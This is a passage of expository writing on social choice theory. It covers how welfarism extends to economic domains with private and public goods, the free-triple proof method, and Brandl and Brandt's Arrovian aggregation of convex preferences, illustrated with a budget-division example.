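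Society could therefore ignore the utility functions and rank distributions by total income. This rule satisfies independence and strong Pareto, since anyone who is better off has a higher income. It treats everyone alike and has no dictator. It also satisfies non-comparability, because rescaling utilities does not change incomes. But it does not rank distributions by a weighted sum of utilities. It always ranks incomes of (4, 1) above (1, 3), while a sum with positive weights would rank (1, 3) higher if Ben's utility rose steeply enough between incomes of 1 and 3.

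### Several goods

With at least two private goods, however, the strong neutrality result of d'Aspremont and Gevers extends to economic domains, as Weymark (1998) showed in *Welfarism on economic domains*. Bordes, Hammond and Le Breton (2004) independently proved such an extension in *Social Welfare Functionals on Restricted Domains and in Economic Environments*, and also covered the corrected form of Roberts's theorem.

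Their method applies the original theorem to three alternatives at a time. A *free triple* is a set of three alternatives to which the domain allows every combination of utilities. For example, three bundles might contain bread and wine in the quantities (1, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 1). Of any two, one has more bread and the other has more wine, so a person who likes both goods may rank the three in any order. This remains true if preferences must be convex, meaning that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than both of them. Even (2, 2) may come last, because some mixtures of the other two contain more of both goods.

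On each free triple, independence and Pareto indifference imply an ordering of utility lists, just as in the original theorem. If two free triples share two alternatives, their orderings are the same, because any two utility lists can occur on the shared pair. The ordering is therefore the same on any two free triples linked by a chain in which each triple shares two alternatives with the next.

When the goods are private, every person needs such a chain of bundles, and all the chains must have the same length because each step changes a complete social alternative. Under a suitable richness condition, a person's chain can return to its starting pair after three or four steps, and Bordes and colleagues add enough of these loops to make the lengths equal.

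Some pairs belong to no free triple. Everyone who likes bread and wine prefers (2, 2) to (1, 1), so the domain never contains the opposite preference. Bordes and colleagues handle these pairs by substitution. Suppose Ann has (1, 1) in one alternative and (2, 2) in another. We choose a profile in which her utilities for these bundles are unchanged and (4, ½) is as good for her as (1, 1). For instance, her utility could be bread + 6 × wine, which gives 7 for (1, 1) and (4, ½), and 14 for (2, 2). Pareto indifference then lets us replace the first alternative with one that gives Ann (4, ½) and makes similar substitutions for the others where necessary. Neither (4, ½) nor (2, 2) contains more of both goods, so the ordering already covers the new comparison.

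Welfarism holds, with or without public goods, when there are at least two private goods, everyone consumes a positive amount of something, and each person's utility may be any continuous, strictly increasing function with convex preferences. Rescaling or shifting a utility function preserves these properties, so the later steps of the proofs work as before. Independence, strong Pareto and unit comparability again imply weak weighted utilitarianism.

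For anonymity, we have to let Ann and Ben exchange tastes for bundles rather than utility functions on social alternatives. Exchanging those utility functions would make Ann's utility depend on Ben's consumption, which the domain forbids. In alternatives where both receive the same bundle, exchanging tastes swaps their utilities, so the weights are equal, as before.

### People who receive nothing

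The theorem fails without the requirement that everyone consume something. For example, society could first minimise the number of people who receive nothing, then break ties by the sum of utilities.

This rule satisfies independence, because the number of people who receive nothing in each alternative depends only on the two alternatives being compared. It also satisfies strong Pareto. An empty bundle is worse for Ann than any other, so if nobody is worse off in x than in y, everyone who receives nothing in x also receives nothing in y. Then either fewer people receive nothing in x, or the numbers are equal and the sum is at least as high in x. In the second case, the sum is strictly higher in x if anyone is better off. The same reasoning gives Pareto indifference. The rule treats people alike, and its ranking does not change if everyone's utilities are multiplied by a common factor or if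 a different constant is added to each person's.

But the rule is not welfarist. Society ranks utilities of (1, 1) in y above (0, 10) in x if Ann receives nothing in x, but does the reverse if both people consume something in both alternatives. This priority for people with nothing disappears because the theorem removes empty bundles from the set of alternatives, not because we add the usual axioms.

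Public goods cause fewer problems because everyone receives the same quantities. If people have the same domain of increasing utility functions, everyone is worse off with no public goods than with any positive amount. Bordes and colleagues show that independence and Pareto indifference alone would let society rank having no public goods above everything else. Weak Pareto rules this out, so the same ordering of utility lists covers all comparisons. Weak Pareto cannot do this with private goods, because one person may have nothing in x while another prefers x to y.

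The richness that preserves welfarism also preserves the impossibility theorems. On similar domains, Bordes and colleagues obtain dictatorship from independence, weak Pareto and non-comparability. Le Breton and Weymark survey many such cases in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains* and conclude that economic restrictions offer no satisfactory escape from Arrow's result, except when the alternatives lie along one dimension and preferences are single-peaked, so that each person likes an alternative less the further it is from their favourite in either direction.

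### Arrow's axioms with convex preferences

A richer domain makes it easier to prove that only one rule satisfies a set of axioms, but harder for any rule to satisfy them. This difficulty does not arise for comparable utilities, because weighted sums satisfy the axioms on every domain, but it does for Arrow's own axioms, which allow only preferences as input. Brandl and Brandt ask how large a domain can be while still allowing an anonymous rule to satisfy Arrow's independence and strong Pareto.

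"Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences" covers alternatives that are lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, or equivalently divisions of a resource such as time or money. Preferences need not be transitive. The main requirements are continuity and convexity. Convexity means, for example, that if q and r are both better than p, every mixture of q and r is better than p. Sonnenschein proved that these two conditions are enough to guarantee that every closed, convex set of lotteries contains one to which no other lottery in the set is preferred.

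Brandl and Brandt argue that this is all that rational choice requires. They prove that choosing such best lotteries is equivalent to choosing consistently in two respects. A lottery chosen from a set must also be chosen from any subset that contains it, and a lottery chosen from each of two sets must be chosen from the set of all their mixtures.

Together with a symmetry condition, continuity and convexity yield a function φ that measures the preference for one outcome over another, with φ(a, b) = −φ(b, a). A person prefers lottery p to lottery q exactly when

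Σ p(a)q(b)φ(a, b) > 0,

where the sum runs over all pairs of outcomes a and b. Expected utility is the special case φ(a, b) = u(a) − u(b). In general, φ need not come from a separate utility for each outcome. If we scale φ so that its largest value is 1, we can add it up across people, much as relative utilitarianism adds scaled utilities.

This sum has the familiar problem with independence. Suppose Ann prefers a to b with strength ½, and Ben prefers b to a with strength 1. Society then prefers b. If the strength of Ann's preference rises to 1, society becomes indifferent. This change in the social ranking violates independence, because Ann's preferences over lotteries between a and b are the same in both cases. She always wants a higher probability of a. The sum can satisfy independence only if all strict preferences between outcomes have the same strength.

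Brandl and Brandt's first theorem shows that no other anonymous rule avoids this restriction. It assumes at least four outcomes and a domain that meets four richness conditions:

- The domain treats all outcomes alike.
- It allows complete indifference.
- It contains the reverse of every preference in it.
- For any preference in the domain and any four or fewer outcomes, it contains a preference that agrees on these outcomes and ranks all of them above some further outcome.

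If an anonymous rule satisfies Arrow's independence and strong Pareto on such a domain, φ(a, b) can only be 1, 0 or −1 for every person and every pair of outcomes. Each person then prefers the lottery that is more likely to give the better outcome. The domain of all such preferences is the largest possible, and it doesn't restrict how people rank the outcomes themselves.

The second theorem assumes at least five outcomes. On any rich domain of these preferences, independence and strong Pareto imply that the social preference is given by a weighted sum of everyone's φ, with constant positive weights. Anonymity makes the weights equal, which leaves only *pairwise utilitarianism*, the additive rule described earlier. Independence here takes the same weaker form as in Schmeidler and Kalai's theorem. Brandl and Brandt note that applying it to every convex set of lotteries would lead to another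 impossibility.

### Dividing a budget

An example of Brandl and Brandt's has 100 delegates and four proposals for dividing a budget between education, transport, health and the military:

| Delegates | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 25 | A, B, C, D |
| 20 | B, A, C, D |
| 45 | C, A, D, B |
| 10 | D, B, C, A |

A beats B by 70 votes to 30, a margin of 40. B beats C and C beats A, each by a margin of 10, so majority rule gives a cycle. Under pairwise utilitarianism, these margins are the social values of φ. We look for a mixture that no proposal beats.

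The solution is ⅙ of A, ⅙ of B and ⅔ of C. Against A, the part from B loses ⅙ × 40 and the part from C gains ⅔ × 10, so the result is a tie. The mixture also ties with B and C, and it beats D by 65. In a three-way cycle like this one, each proposal's share is proportional to the margin between the other two, so C gets four times as much as A or B. The resulting budget is 25% for education, 26.7% for transport, 30% for health and 18.3% for the military. Withdrawing D would not change this budget.

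If individuals and society must also obey expected utility theory, the set of possible preferences shrinks further. Brandl and Brandt show that on a rich domain an anonymous rule can then exist only if each person divides the outcomes into at most two classes, approved and disapproved. With at least four outcomes, the only such rule is approval voting, which adds up utilities of 1 for approved outcomes and 0 for disapproved ones.

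Without expected utility, people's own preferences can contain cycles even when they rank the outcomes transitively. Suppose Ann ranks a above b above c above d, and consider three lotteries:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| q | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| r | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

She prefers p to q because p gives the better outcome with probability 0.6. She prefers q to r because q does better with probability 0.4 and worse with probability 0.36. But she prefers r to p because r gives the better outcome with probability 0.6. Brandl and Brandt cite experiments by Butler and Pogrebna that found significant evidence for this way of comparing lotteries.

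This assumption is much harder to accept as a description of everyone. A person with such preferences would turn down a certain $99 for a 51% chance of $100 and a 49% chance of nothing, because the gamble is more likely to give the better result. In the budget example, it also means that spending on a department can't have diminishing returns, and that the value of one department's budget can't depend on another's.
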